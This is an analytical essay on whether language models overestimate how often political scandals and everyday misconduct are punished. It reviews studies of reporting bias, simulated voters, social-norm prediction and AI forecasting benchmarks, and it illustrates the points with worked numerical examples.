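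A resignation gives reporters a dated event to cover, followed by articles about the successor and perhaps a special election, while a politician who survives a scandal may drop out of the news. Suppose 33 of every 100 scandals end in a departure, and each departure produces three times as much text as a survival. Departures would then account for 99 of every 166 units of text, or about 60%, and a model that estimated the departure rate from this share would almost double the true rate.

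The factor of three is invented, and the evidence for this premise is mostly indirect. *Large scale analysis of violent death count in daily newspapers* (2020) cites a study of two American newspapers in 1975, in which the papers over-reported violent and catastrophic deaths and under-reported every form of disease. Newspapers may similarly over-report political careers that end in scandal.

Which allegations become scandals could also matter. In *Media Scandals Are Political Events*, Nyhan studied when the mainstream press treated allegations against US governors as scandals between 1977 and 2010. Governors with low approval ratings had more scandals, and more intense ones. Unpopular governors are presumably also easier to remove, so misconduct that the press covers as scandal probably ends careers more often than misconduct in general. But the base rates count only scandals, so this selection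 alone wouldn't lead a model to overestimate how often scandals end careers.

Politicians who survive scandals also get coverage, sometimes more than those who resign, because a politician who refuses to resign can be in the news for months. Much recent writing also claims that scandals no longer matter. A model that learned mainly from such text could underestimate how much scandals hurt politicians. Which kind of text is more common is an empirical question, and the balance may differ between famous and obscure politicians.

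There is better evidence that wrongdoers in stories get the endings they deserve, at least for crime. *Clearing Crime In Prime-Time* (Rhineberger-Dunn, Briggs and Rader, 2016) compared four crime dramas with real police data. The fictional police solved a far larger share of their cases than the national average. Several features normally associated with a case being solved also had a different relationship to the outcome on screen. Someone who learned about policing from these programs would therefore expect too many arrests and look for the wrong signs of one, which is close to the definition of a punishment prior.

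The American comics industry's code of 1954, reprinted in History Matters' *Good Shall Triumph over Evil*, required every story to end with "the criminal punished for his misdeeds." It also banned showing government officials in a way that created disrespect for authority, so a comic about a corrupt senator would have been hard to publish. Fiction about political scandals may not follow the same pattern as fiction about crime.

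It is also uncertain how much such stories change what people expect. Bilandzic and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Appel in which people who watched more fictional television believed more strongly in a just world. In their own survey of German adults, people who watched more television overall also held this belief more strongly, but people who watched more crime drama did not. The survey measured viewing and belief only once, so people who already believed in a just world may have watched more television.

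*Reporting bias* is the mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. For example, *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) notes that plane crashes get far more mentions in the news than motorcycle crashes, though motorcycle crashes may be more common. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) suggests that this bias is one reason models have trouble telling likely events from unlikely ones.

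Larger models may correct for some of this reporting bias. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models for the typical colors of objects, which writers seldom mention because readers know them. Smaller models had exaggerated the bias in text, but very large ones overcame some forms of it. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) reports that models trained on images and captions did not get better with more data or larger size at the kinds of reasoning that captions leave out, though it notes that this could change at much larger scales. Neither result settles the question for scandals. Many kinds of text give the color of a banana, but few sources besides reports of scandals show how often state legislators resign.

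The strongest objection to the third premise is that models can learn *conditional* rates, or how often something happens in particular circumstances. A model's training text may report both that a senator resigned and that his party had abandoned him, and it may also include Basinger's figures. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) tested models on eighty Bayesian networks, which specify how the probability of one event depends on others. The probabilities that models gave in their answers were meaningful, but estimates taken from their raw probabilities for the next piece of text were worse than random numbers. So a model's answer about a probability doesn't just reflect which words usually come next.

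Still, these estimates can be rough. *OpenEstimate* (2025) asked models to estimate 178 real-world statistics and found that they often did no better than someone who had looked at a handful of cases. If the true departure rate is one third, an estimate from five cases has a standard error of 21 points. Errors of that size could easily produce a forecast of either 55% or 12%, so they don't by themselves create a punishment prior, which requires errors that lean in one direction.

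**Training as an assistant.** Post-training turns a model into a helpful and harmless assistant. If the people or programs that grade its answers prefer those in which wrongdoing has consequences, the model could learn to write in such consequences. Direct evidence of this preference is lacking, but finished models do tend to write morally neat fiction. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,272 human stories with stories that five models wrote from the same premises. The models' stories spelled out their themes more, had neater plots, and gave their protagonists fewer morally ambiguous choices.

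This comparison can't show whether post-training caused the difference. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) compares how models continue the same story before and after post-training, and in one example the later model turned a difficult decision into a simpler moral statement. But a story with a simple moral needn't end in punishment. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) reports that models' stories are uniformly positive in tone, so a story about a disgraced politician might end in forgiveness.

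In a more relevant experiment, moral judgment affected answers to a factual question. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) tested three small models on stories about people who knowingly caused a side effect they didn't care about. In one, a man releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies. People tend to call such side effects intentional when they are harmful but not when they are beneficial. Before fine-tuning, the models rated harmful effects 0.06 to 0.51 points more intentional than beneficial ones on a scale from 0 to 10. After fine-tuning, the gap was 1.60 to 3.83 points.

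A model that treats badness as evidence of intention might also treat it as evidence of punishment, but this experiment isn't enough to show that. The models without fine-tuning may also have shown a small gap partly because they were poor at following the instruction to give a rating. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that a version of Llama rated the world as less good and less safe after post-training than before, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that post-training teaches models that everything works out as it should.

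Together, the premises make a punishment prior plausible but don't establish one. The second premise is well supported for crime stories, the third is only partly true, and the first and fourth rest mostly on analogy.

### Four other explanations

A model could overestimate punishment for at least four other reasons, each of which predicts a different pattern of errors:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What a punishment prior predicts |
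|---|---|---|
| Yes-bias | "Will resign" and "will still be in office" both get too high a probability | The first is too high and the second too low |
| Outdated base rate | Errors depend on the era, for minor and grave acts alike | Errors grow with blame within each era |
| Coverage effect | The excess grows with the number of articles about the same act | The number of articles makes no difference |
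| Confusing "should" with "will" | The excess shrinks when the two are asked separately | The excess remains |

*Yes-bias* is the easiest to detect. Suppose a model gives a 45% chance that the legislator will have resigned by June 1 and, in a separate conversation, a 75% chance that she will still be in office then. The two can't both happen, so the probabilities shouldn't add up to more than 100%, but they add up to 120%. Someone who asked only about resignation could wrongly attribute the inflated forecast to a punishment prior.

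Models may be relying on an *outdated base rate*, since they can be poor at tracking social change. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) had models estimate how acceptable everyday behavior is now and was twenty years earlier, then compared the estimated changes with those in two surveys covering 26 societies. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 got the direction of change right 46% to 52% of the time. Always guessing that norms had loosened would have been right 56% of the time. If models are just as poor at tracking changes in how politicians fare after scandals, and more politicians now survive them, the models will overestimate departures in recent scandals but do well on older ones.

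The *coverage effect* is hard to measure because coverage does matter. Hamel and Miller detected lost votes only when the New York Times covered a scandal, so a forecaster should respond to coverage to some extent and errs only by responding more than the facts justify. A finding by Nyhan could help to measure this error. Governors were less likely to have a media scandal when a natural disaster in a neighboring state was taking up space in the news. Such a disaster changes how much reporters write about an allegation but not how serious the allegation is.

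*Confusing "should" with "will"* most resembles a punishment prior, because the worse the act, the stronger the case that the politician should go. The excess would then grow with blame, as the definition requires, unless the model was asked separately whether the politician should go and whether they will. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of confusion in GPT-4 in *Exploring Value Biases*. They asked it for the average amount of various things, such as hours of television a day, then for the ideal amount, and then for the first number that came to mind. In 24 of 36 categories, the spontaneous number was on the ideal side of the average.

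That count is weaker evidence than it seems. Many of the spontaneous numbers were close to 3 whatever the question, including 3.7 calories a day. Since the ideal was usually lower than the average, a tendency to answer "about 3" would often look like a drift toward the ideal. A second experiment avoids this problem. Sivaprasad and colleagues invented a hobby called "glubbing," gave the model the weekly hours of 100 imaginary people, and described the hobby as healthy or harmful. The model's spontaneous numbers were higher when the hobby was described as healthy and lower when it was described as harmful, but when asked for the average, the model was roughly right. If forecasts of scandals work the same way, a model that predicts a corrupt minister "will" resign may give a better answer when asked directly how often such ministers resign.

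More than one of these causes can operate at once. If a model leans toward answering yes and also expects wrongdoing to be punished, its probability for "will resign" would be far too high, but its probability for "will still be in office" might look accurate because the two errors would cancel out.

### A minor offense and a grave one

Chris Lee gave up his House seat over a shirtless photograph, while Ken Paxton survived an impeachment and later won a Senate nomination. If Paxton did abuse his office, which he denies, his conduct was much more serious than Lee's, and a model that ranked the two men's chances of removal by blame would have wrongly put Paxton's higher.

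But that mistake alone wouldn't show a punishment prior, because the cases differed in more than blame. Lee didn't fight the story, while Paxton disputed the charges and had loyal supporters. The table below uses invented base rates for four kinds of case, with the excess in parentheses. Model A has a punishment prior, and Model B gives 45% for every scandal.

| Act | Circumstances favor | Base rate | Model A | Model B |
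|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | removal | 60% | 65% (+5) | 45% (−15) |
| Grave | survival | 25% | 45% (+20) | 45% (+20) |
| Minor | survival | 10% | 15% (+5) | 45% (+35) |
| Grave | removal | 75% | 95% (+20) | 45% (−30) |

The first two rows resemble Lee and Paxton. In both models the excess is larger for the grave act, even though Model B's predictions don't depend on what anyone did. The models differ in the other two rows, where Model A is again 15 points further above the base rate for the grave act than for the minor one, while Model B's largest excess is for the minor act. Famous pairs of cases are memorable because their outcomes seem reversed, so almost all of them are of the kind in the first two rows.

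Someone also has to rate how blameworthy each act was, and knowing the outcome can distort that rating. Lerner's participants thought worse of a woman because they had watched her suffer. People who know that Lee lost his career over a photograph may likewise assume his act was serious, and if they rate it that way, the case no longer looks like a minor offense that ended a career. The ratings should therefore come from people who have read what the politician did but not what happened next.

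## Whether models expect more punishment than people do

No published study appears to have measured the excess defined above for politicians. Doing so would require a model's forecasts for many scandals and a matching base rate for each. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) did something similar for everyday misconduct in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, asking people and six models how others would react. The models expected more punishment than people did. They agreed with people least about how strangers would react, since people mostly expected strangers not to get involved.

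### Reactions to everyday offenses

Rai and colleagues built a dataset called NormReact from 450 situations, about 90 for each of five areas of morality. They took these from a collection that pairs everyday situations with moral rules of thumb, and kept only those in which the rule condemned what the person did. In one, a man wears his friend's and his brother's underwear. The 871 raters, recruited through the online panel Prolific, read three situations each, and at least three people rated every situation. Raters called 73% of the situations morally wrong.

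The raters said what observers would do and what they should do, choosing from eight responses: nothing, gossip, verbal confrontation, physical confrontation, informing an authority, staying away, praise and celebration. Rai and colleagues counted gossip, both kinds of confrontation, informing an authority and staying away as sanctions. They asked separately about close ties (family and close friends), weak ties (such as coworkers and acquaintances) and strangers. They put the same questions to three closed models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) and three freely downloadable open models (GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 12B).

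People expected a lot of restraint, especially from strangers. They expected close ties to do nothing 22% of the time, weak ties 38% and strangers 60%. They expected direct confrontation 35% of the time from close ties, 12.5% from weak ties and 8% from strangers. Rai and colleagues attribute this pattern to who has the standing to object. A sister may tell a man off for borrowing her brother's clothes, but a stranger who told him off would also be breaking a norm.

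All six models predicted sanctions, mostly gossip and verbal confrontation, where people expected none. The open models were further off, overpredicting gossip among weak ties by up to 66% and observers' anger by up to 27%. The closed models overpredicted contempt among weak ties and strangers by up to 18%. The closed models and GPT-OSS also shifted toward "do nothing" for strangers, which partly matched the human pattern.

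The open models also rated the acts as more wrong than people did, which could explain part of why they expected more punishment. That can't explain why GPT-5.2, Gemini and Claude also expected more punishment than people did, because GPT-5.2 and Gemini rated the acts about as wrong as people did, and Claude rated them as less wrong.

### How well the models classified reactions

In a second analysis, Rai and colleagues reduced each answer to whether observers would impose any sanction, and compared the models with the majority of raters. They scored the models with F1, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of a model's predicted sanctions that the raters also expected. Recall is the share of the sanctions raters expected that the model predicted. The average F1 fell from 0.80 for close ties to 0.70 for weak ties and 0.48 for strangers. (Elsewhere in the paper the averages for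 close and weak ties are 0.69 and 0.56, but the decline is much the same.)

Rai and colleagues take this decline as a sign that models struggle with strangers' restraint. But F1 tends to fall whenever the thing being predicted gets rarer. The last row of this table shows what a rule that *always* predicts a sanction would score, if the shares of answers were also the shares of situations:

| | Close ties | Weak ties | Strangers |
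|---|---|---|---|
| People expect observers to do nothing | 22% | 38% | 60% |
| Models' average F1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| F1 of always predicting a sanction | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.57 |

The last row is approximate and slightly generous, because praise and celebration also count as no sanction. Still, a rule that uses no information about strangers shows the same decline as the models, so the decline is poor evidence about what models have learned. Comparing how often people and models chose each response gives better evidence that the models are harsh.

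Like the Brier score, F1 doesn't show the direction of an error. On whether strangers would feel anger, contempt or disgust, Claude had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.73, and Llama had 0.69 and 0.96. Their F1 scores are close, at about 0.76 and 0.80. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of predicted reactions for each one that raters expected, which is 0.91 for Claude and 1.39 for Llama. Llama therefore predicted condemnation from strangers 39% more often than the raters did. Claude predicted it 9% less often, although its predictions of what observers would do were too harsh.

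### What the excess could mean

If a model has a punishment prior, then by definition the excess punishment it predicts should grow with blame but not with the circumstances that make punishment likely. NormReact offers some support for the link with blame. Among people, the chance of a sanction rose gradually with the strength of the observer's emotions and with how wrong the act seemed. In several models it rose steeply, and a sanction was close to certain at moderate strength. Such a model would show its largest excess for moderate offenses, since people also expect sanctions for the worst ones. However, this comparison relies on each model's own ratings of emotion, and a model may rate as moderate the anger that a person would call strong.

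The second half of the definition fits less well. It excludes errors in handling circumstances, and social distance is a circumstance that the models handled badly, much like the model that didn't account for the party leaders' support for the legislator.

The list of responses could also have produced some of the excess. Five of the eight options are sanctions and only one is doing nothing, so a model that chose at random would predict sanctions 62.5% of the time, far more than people expect from strangers. The models weren't choosing at random, since they repeatedly chose gossip and verbal confrontation, but including more ways to do nothing might have brought their answers closer to people's. The models may also have given the most likely answer every time. If 55% of people expect gossip in some situation, a model that always answers "gossip" matches the most common human answer but overpredicts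 gossip by 45 percentage points.

Rai and colleagues suggest that models expect more punishment than people do because training text contains more outrage than restraint, post-training rewards decisive answers, or safety policies encourage models to condemn. They tested only models that had been through post-training, so they can't tell which explanation is right.

The result also may not apply directly to scandals, because NormReact compares models with what raters expect observers to do, not with what observers actually did. Rai and colleagues note that people tend to overestimate how strongly others enforce norms. If strangers do nothing 80% of the time, a model that matched the raters' 60% would still overestimate sanctions by 20 points, and the models' true excess would be larger than measured.

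The offenses were also private ones, such as wearing a brother's underwear, which a stranger has no standing to confront. Voters, party leaders and ethics committees all have formal authority to punish a politician, so the restraint that the models missed may matter less in politics. On the other hand, a party that needs a senator's seat has a reason to protect him if he is accused of bribery, and few people who commit private offenses have similar protection. NormReact makes a punishment prior in political forecasts more plausible, but it doesn't show how large one would be.

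### "Should" and "will"

Confusing "should" with "will" can't fully explain why models overpredicted punishment in the NormReact results. If it did, the excess should shrink when the two questions are asked separately. Rai and colleagues asked them separately, and the models still overpredicted punishment when asked what observers would do. Their answers shifted from gossip to verbal confrontation when the question was what observers should do, while people preferred restraint in both cases.

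*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) reports a much wider gap. In its scenarios, someone witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary. The crime has four levels of severity, from a shove in a hallway to a beating that puts the victim in the hospital. The offender may be a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. Six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered one of three questions about each case: is reporting the crime right, do people report it, and do you report it?

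The models endorsed reporting an offender far more often than they predicted that people would do it. When asked whether reporting was right, each model had a median rate of yes answers above 0.9. When asked whether people do report, the models said yes about half the time on average, and less often when the witness had a closer relationship with the offender. For example, o3-mini answered that it was right to report a best friend who had broken into a house, but that people don't do so out of loyalty.

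Four annotators judged 80 of the cases, and the models' predictions correlated strongly with their answers. But the annotators judged whether a case *should* be reported, so their agreement with the models is little evidence of how often real witnesses go to the police. The predicted figure of one half could be far too high, far too low or about right.

The third question, "do you report it," has the most awkward result for anyone who uses models to stand in for people. On average, the models' answer was yes more than 90% of the time, which is close to their answers about what is right and far from their predictions about people. Training may be part of the reason, since the gap between "should" and "would" in differently post-trained versions of two OLMo models varied with the type of training and the size of the model.

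The models' own decisions differed from their predictions about people. This is consistent with experiments by Sivaprasad and colleagues, in which GPT-4 was roughly right when asked about averages, but the numbers it gave spontaneously were shifted toward an ideal.

### Stories in which nobody is punished

A model that strongly expects punishment might also misread accounts in which none occurs, for example by reporting that a man was scolded when nobody spoke to him. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) allows a rough check of this. It tested five models on 30 stories, each presented both as text and as a comic strip. The stories cover five norms, such as knocking before entering a room and not littering. In some, a person breaks the norm and nobody reacts; in others, a bystander gently advises the offender or scolds them. The models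 answered eight questions about each story, including whether anyone scolded the offender.

The models showed no sign of expecting extra punishment. On the comic strips, they did best on the versions with no reaction and those with gentle advice. They did worst, in both text and pictures, on stories in which a bystander punishes other bystanders for failing to react. Chowdhury and colleagues attribute this to the number of steps needed to follow such a story.

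The study didn't test the difference between punished and unpunished violations statistically, and each version had only five stories in each format. The stories also tell or show what happened, so the models were reporting outcomes rather than predicting them. A model can correctly report that nobody scolded a litterer and still expect the next litterer to be scolded.

### Predicting the results of experiments

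Researchers can ask a model to predict what observers would do, or they can have it answer as those people would. Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026, *Nature*) used the second method. They gathered 70 survey experiments with 119,330 American participants and prompted GPT-4 to answer as many different Americans would, with and without the message or description that each experiment tested. They took the difference between the two sets of answers as the predicted effect.

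GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. The correlation held for studies that weren't public before GPT-4's knowledge cutoff, so the model wasn't just remembering results. But it overestimated the size of the effects, by a factor of about two according to Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. If a news report about a candidate's expenses lowered their support by 5 points in a survey, a model with this tendency would predict a drop of about 10.

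Testing a model only on scandals can't show whether it is biased toward expecting punishment or overestimates the effects of news in general. GPT-4 exaggerated effects across a whole archive of experiments, so it might also double the benefit of an endorsement or a good economic report. Overestimated losses from scandals are evidence of a bias toward punishment only if they are larger than the same model's errors about other kinds of news.

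Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, reanalyzed the same archive and compared GPT-4's predictions with a constant forecast of zero effect. They counted a prediction as a match if it was demonstrably within 0.20 standard deviations of the human result, a margin based on the conventional size of a small effect. Of the 156 comparisons that the original researchers had hypotheses about, GPT-4 matched 58 and the zero forecast matched 72. GPT-4 matched 16 of the 84 comparisons that the zero forecast did not match, while a simulation that added only random noise to zero would have matched one or two.

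GPT-4's predictions contained useful information about these experiments, but exaggeration hid much of it. When Shao and colleagues rescaled all the predictions by a factor estimated from the other studies, the improvement in squared error over always predicting zero rose from 10% to 66%. The ranking of the effects was informative even before rescaling. If the same is true of scandals, a model could be fairly good at predicting which of two stories will hurt a candidate more, but bad at predicting how much either will.

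Newer models may not exaggerate in this way. Shao and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5.5 play the participants in two experiments on climate change. In one, researchers told participants that 79% of Americans favor national efforts against global warming. The tests found no sign that the model overestimated the effects on what people intended to do, and ruled out an average overestimate above 0.08 standard deviations. The model greatly underestimated the effect on beliefs about what other people think, which changed by 0.065 standard deviations in the simulated participants and 0.351 in the real ones. Two experiments on one topic can't show that the problem has gone away, but they are a reason not to assume that a current model doubles every effect.

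Language models have a weaker record of predicting behavior outside surveys. According to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), the 2024 working paper by Hewitt and colleagues, which used the same method, reported low correlations with field experiments. An automated system in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) did better, predicting the outcomes of 276 field experiments from the economics literature with 78% accuracy. Experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas were among the hardest for it to predict, and a scandal usually involves at least one of these.

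### Simulated voters

No published study appears to have tested whether simulated voters punish scandal-hit politicians as much as real voters do. Of the two closest studies, the *Political Scandals Experiment* presents candidates with financial or personal scandals to real respondents, and uses a language model only to write scripts for simulated debates. The other, *Modelling the Impact of Scandals* (2021), simulated the 2017 French presidential election without language models. In that simulation, scandals could decide the result, but the researchers had not yet checked whether it reproduced the actual vote.

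Studies of simulated respondents in other political experiments suggest what a test might find. In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) repeated six conjoint studies using five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to simulate respondents with the same demographic profiles as the original participants. Two of the studies concerned women as political candidates, and none concerned scandals.

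The simulated respondents usually got the direction of an effect right, but their estimates of its size were often off by more than 5 percentage points, which is about the size of a typical effect in such studies. They did worst at reproducing individual choices, and the results could change with the model. Hung and colleagues deliberately avoided the most advanced models, so current ones might do better. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with GPT-4o in three experiments on foreign policy. The simulated participants got the direction right in all three when they decided alone, and in five of six comparisons when they decided in groups, but they could misjudge the size.

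Voters' response to a corrupt candidate would be especially hard for models to predict, because it depends on trade-offs. Breitenstein (2019) used a conjoint experiment to study why people condemn corruption harshly but punish it only mildly at elections, and found that respondents were more forgiving of a corrupt candidate who belonged to the party they preferred or had a good economic record. To reproduce that result, a model has to reflect not only people's dislike of corruption but also how much of it partisans will tolerate to keep the other party out. Hung and colleagues found that models were much better at matching how often respondents chose each trait than at matching how they combined traits.

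Passing a general check of realism wouldn't settle the question either, because a simulated electorate can have the right share of Republicans and a believable spread of opinions and still react wrongly to a scandal. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes this argument about treatment effects in general. *PoliticalSim* (2026), for instance, reproduces the tendency of richer voters to support conservative parties, but that doesn't show how those voters react when their candidate faces charges. *FlockVote* (2025), another election simulation, warns that such agents can change their answers when only the wording of the prompt changes.

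### When a perfect simulation is still wrong

Even a future model that overcame all these problems and reproduced survey answers exactly would overestimate how much scandals hurt candidates in elections, because survey answers differ from votes. It would predict the 32-point loss from the survey experiments that Incerti reviewed, far more than candidates lost in field experiments or House elections.

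An invented example shows how a scandal's effect in a survey can differ from its effect in an election. A candidate would win 60% of the vote without a scandal, and the scandal lowers that by 32 points in a survey where every respondent has just read about it. In the election, only half the voters hear of the scandal, which reduces the loss to 16 points. Two-thirds of the voters who would have deserted the candidate then stay because they want the other party even less, which reduces the loss to about 5 points. The candidate wins with about 55%, whereas a model that simulated the survey perfectly would have predicted a defeat with 28%.

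The correction for this has to come from election results, but few datasets connect scandals to votes in enough detail to provide one. Imitating survey respondents better can't fix the problem. The rescaling that helped GPT-4 can't fix it either if the factor comes from other surveys, because it would only bring the forecast closer to 32 points.

The way researchers question simulated voters may add another error. They usually describe a voter and ask the model to choose as that person would. This is closer to asking "do you report it?" than "do people report it?", and in *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* the first question got yes answers nearly twice as often as the second. A detailed description of a loyal partisan might make the model rely less on its own standards, though nobody seems to have tested this with a corrupt candidate. Until someone does, asking a model what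 share of a party's voters will stay with their candidate is probably safer than asking it to answer as one of those voters.

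## Errors in forecasting political events

Most people who want to know whether a politician will survive a scandal ask a model for the odds rather than simulate an electorate. The best AI forecasting systems now match top human forecasters on yes-or-no questions, but that result is an average over many subjects, so the systems could still be consistently wrong about one of them.

### Where AI forecasters stand

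Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests between bots and a team of ten elite human forecasters called Pros. The Pros won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026, when Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions. In summer 2026, they beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935).

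The result depends on which bots are on the team. A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest lost to the Pros by 12 points per question. Four of the ten Pros finished above every individual bot.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people selected for their exceptional accuracy. In October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081 (lower is better), according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all date from 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Good Judgment has a commercial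 interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026.

Contests where people and bots answer the same questions at the same time avoid this problem, and bots do well in them too. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August. A year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

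Most leading systems are specialized and use software to search for news and combine several forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimated in November that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind them. A chatbot asked about a minister is therefore probably a somewhat weaker forecaster than the systems that matched the Pros.

Many ForecastBench scores also depend on market probabilities, which wouldn't be available for most scandals. Half of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and the prompts usually include the market's probability. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examines the effect of including it, using an index on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50% scores 50. ForecastBench's own test models scored 68.1 with the market's probability and 51.5 without it. A forecaster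 who simply repeated that probability would have scored 70.9.

The superforecasters also saw the market's probability, so the comparison with them was fair in that respect. The test models had no search tools, and a model with good news access would probably do better than 51.5. But most state legislators have no prediction markets about them, so a system that gets much of its accuracy from market prices would lose that advantage when asked about these legislators.

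ForecastBench divides its questions into market questions and questions generated from data series, so its published scores don't show how well models forecast resignations. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) sorts questions by subject, but its five kinds of political question, such as elections and domestic policy, don't include scandals.

A large error about scandals would barely affect an overall score. Suppose that 5 of 500 questions concern scandals, and that a model overestimates the chance of removal by 30 percentage points on each. This raises its expected Brier score by 0.30², or 0.09, on those five questions, but by only 0.0009 on all 500. A system could therefore match the superforecasters' overall score and still have a strong punishment prior.

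### Overestimating the chance of "yes"

The average direction of models' errors is easier to find than their error on scandals. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave three older models 568 Metaculus questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. The models saw each question and its background but no news. All three overestimated how often the answer would be yes:

| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
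|---|---|---|---|
| Average signed error | +0.12 | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| Brier score | 0.183 | 0.161 | 0.182 |

The models may have memorized some of the answers. On 27% of the questions, all three models were correct and more than 95% confident, which Spiro treats as a sign of memorization. Errors on those questions were close to zero, so the average overestimate on the remaining 414 must have been roughly 0.10 to 0.19. Some of the 27% may have been easy rather than memorized, in which case the models' usual overestimate lies between the averages for all the questions and those for the remaining 414.

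A positive average signed error could mean that models lean toward yes, or that they hedge by staying closer to 50% than the facts justify. Hedging can produce a positive average because questions on forecasting sites often resolve no. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) sampled 500 questions from four forecasting sites, and only 15% resolved yes. A forecaster who always answered 50% would have had an average signed error of +0.35 on those questions without favoring either answer.

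Hedging can make a model's forecasts too high for one office and too low for another, because base rates differ between offices. In Basinger's data, 33% of representatives and 58% of senators involved in scandals didn't win another term. A model that always answers 50% would overestimate departures from the House by 17 points and underestimate departures from the Senate by 8. A researcher who tested it only on the House could easily mistake its hedging for a general tendency to overestimate the damage scandals do.

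Spiro found that the three models' errors were highly correlated (0.77 on average) and concluded that consulting all three is barely more informative than consulting one. If so, when three models agree that a minister will resign, their agreement is little more evidence than one model's prediction.

But part of that correlation comes from the way Spiro calculated it. Every model's signed error on a question contains the same outcome. Suppose that 30% of the questions resolve yes and two forecasters pick their probabilities at random, independently of each other, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The outcomes have a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which both sets of errors share, and each forecaster's random choices add 0.04:

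correlation of errors = 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.04) = 0.84

Two forecasters with nothing in common would therefore be more strongly correlated than the models were. Spiro's models may still share biases, since they learned from much of the same text, but the 0.77 correlation can't establish that. A better test would compare the models' forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't.

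Spiro suggests that models inherited their biases from people, including "narrative biases." That would support the idea that models learned a punishment prior from stories, but he didn't measure whether any forecast followed a story pattern. His evidence is that models and Metaculus users overestimated in similar subject areas before ChatGPT's release. The correlation was 0.87, but it is based on only five subject areas and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

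Much of the similarity between the models' errors and those of Metaculus users comes from technology questions, where both overestimated by about 25 points on average. The technology category had only 16 questions from before ChatGPT's release, and the correlation falls to 0.55 without that category. In geopolitics, the category with the most questions, both overestimated by 7 points.

### Asking about both outcomes

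Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tested 16 models with *inverted pairs*, a method that can reveal a yes-bias. They wrote 60 short scenarios without a known answer and asked in separate prompts for the probability of a good outcome and the probability that it would not happen. In one scenario, a student who has attended most classes but finds some topics unfamiliar is about to take an exam. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, and the *skew* measures how far they are from doing so:

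skew = P(good) − (100 − P(bad)) = P(good) + P(bad) − 100

In one example, GPT-5.4 gave the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of not passing, a skew of 72 + 20 − 100 = −8 points. But its average skew across all the scenarios was +10.0. Fourteen of the 16 models had a positive average, up to +16.6. The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged −5.1 and −7.7.

A positive skew, which Cho and Koshiyama call optimism, is closer to a yes-bias. Suppose the student's true chance of passing is 50%. A consistent optimist might give 60% for passing and 40% for not passing, which is a skew of zero. A model that adds 5 points to whatever outcome it is asked about gives 55% for both, which is a skew of +10. In a smaller run with six models, Gemini Pro 3.1 was labeled "optimistic" because its skew was positive, even though it gave bad outcomes a higher average probability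 (56%) than good ones (48%).

This makes the skew useful for scandals, because a model that consistently expects too much punishment would also have a skew of zero. The table applies three invented errors to Basinger's rates. The first model adds 10 points to every answer, the second hedges by going halfway to 50%, and the third expects 15 points too many departures:

| | Representative leaves (actual rate 33%) | Senator leaves (actual rate 58%) | Skew |
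|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-bias | 43% | 68% | +20 |
| Hedging | 42% | 54% | 0 |
| Expecting too many departures | 48% | 73% | 0 |

Hedging and a bias toward answering "yes" produce almost the same forecast for a representative. The skew reveals the bias toward "yes", and the senator's case distinguishes hedging from expecting too many departures.

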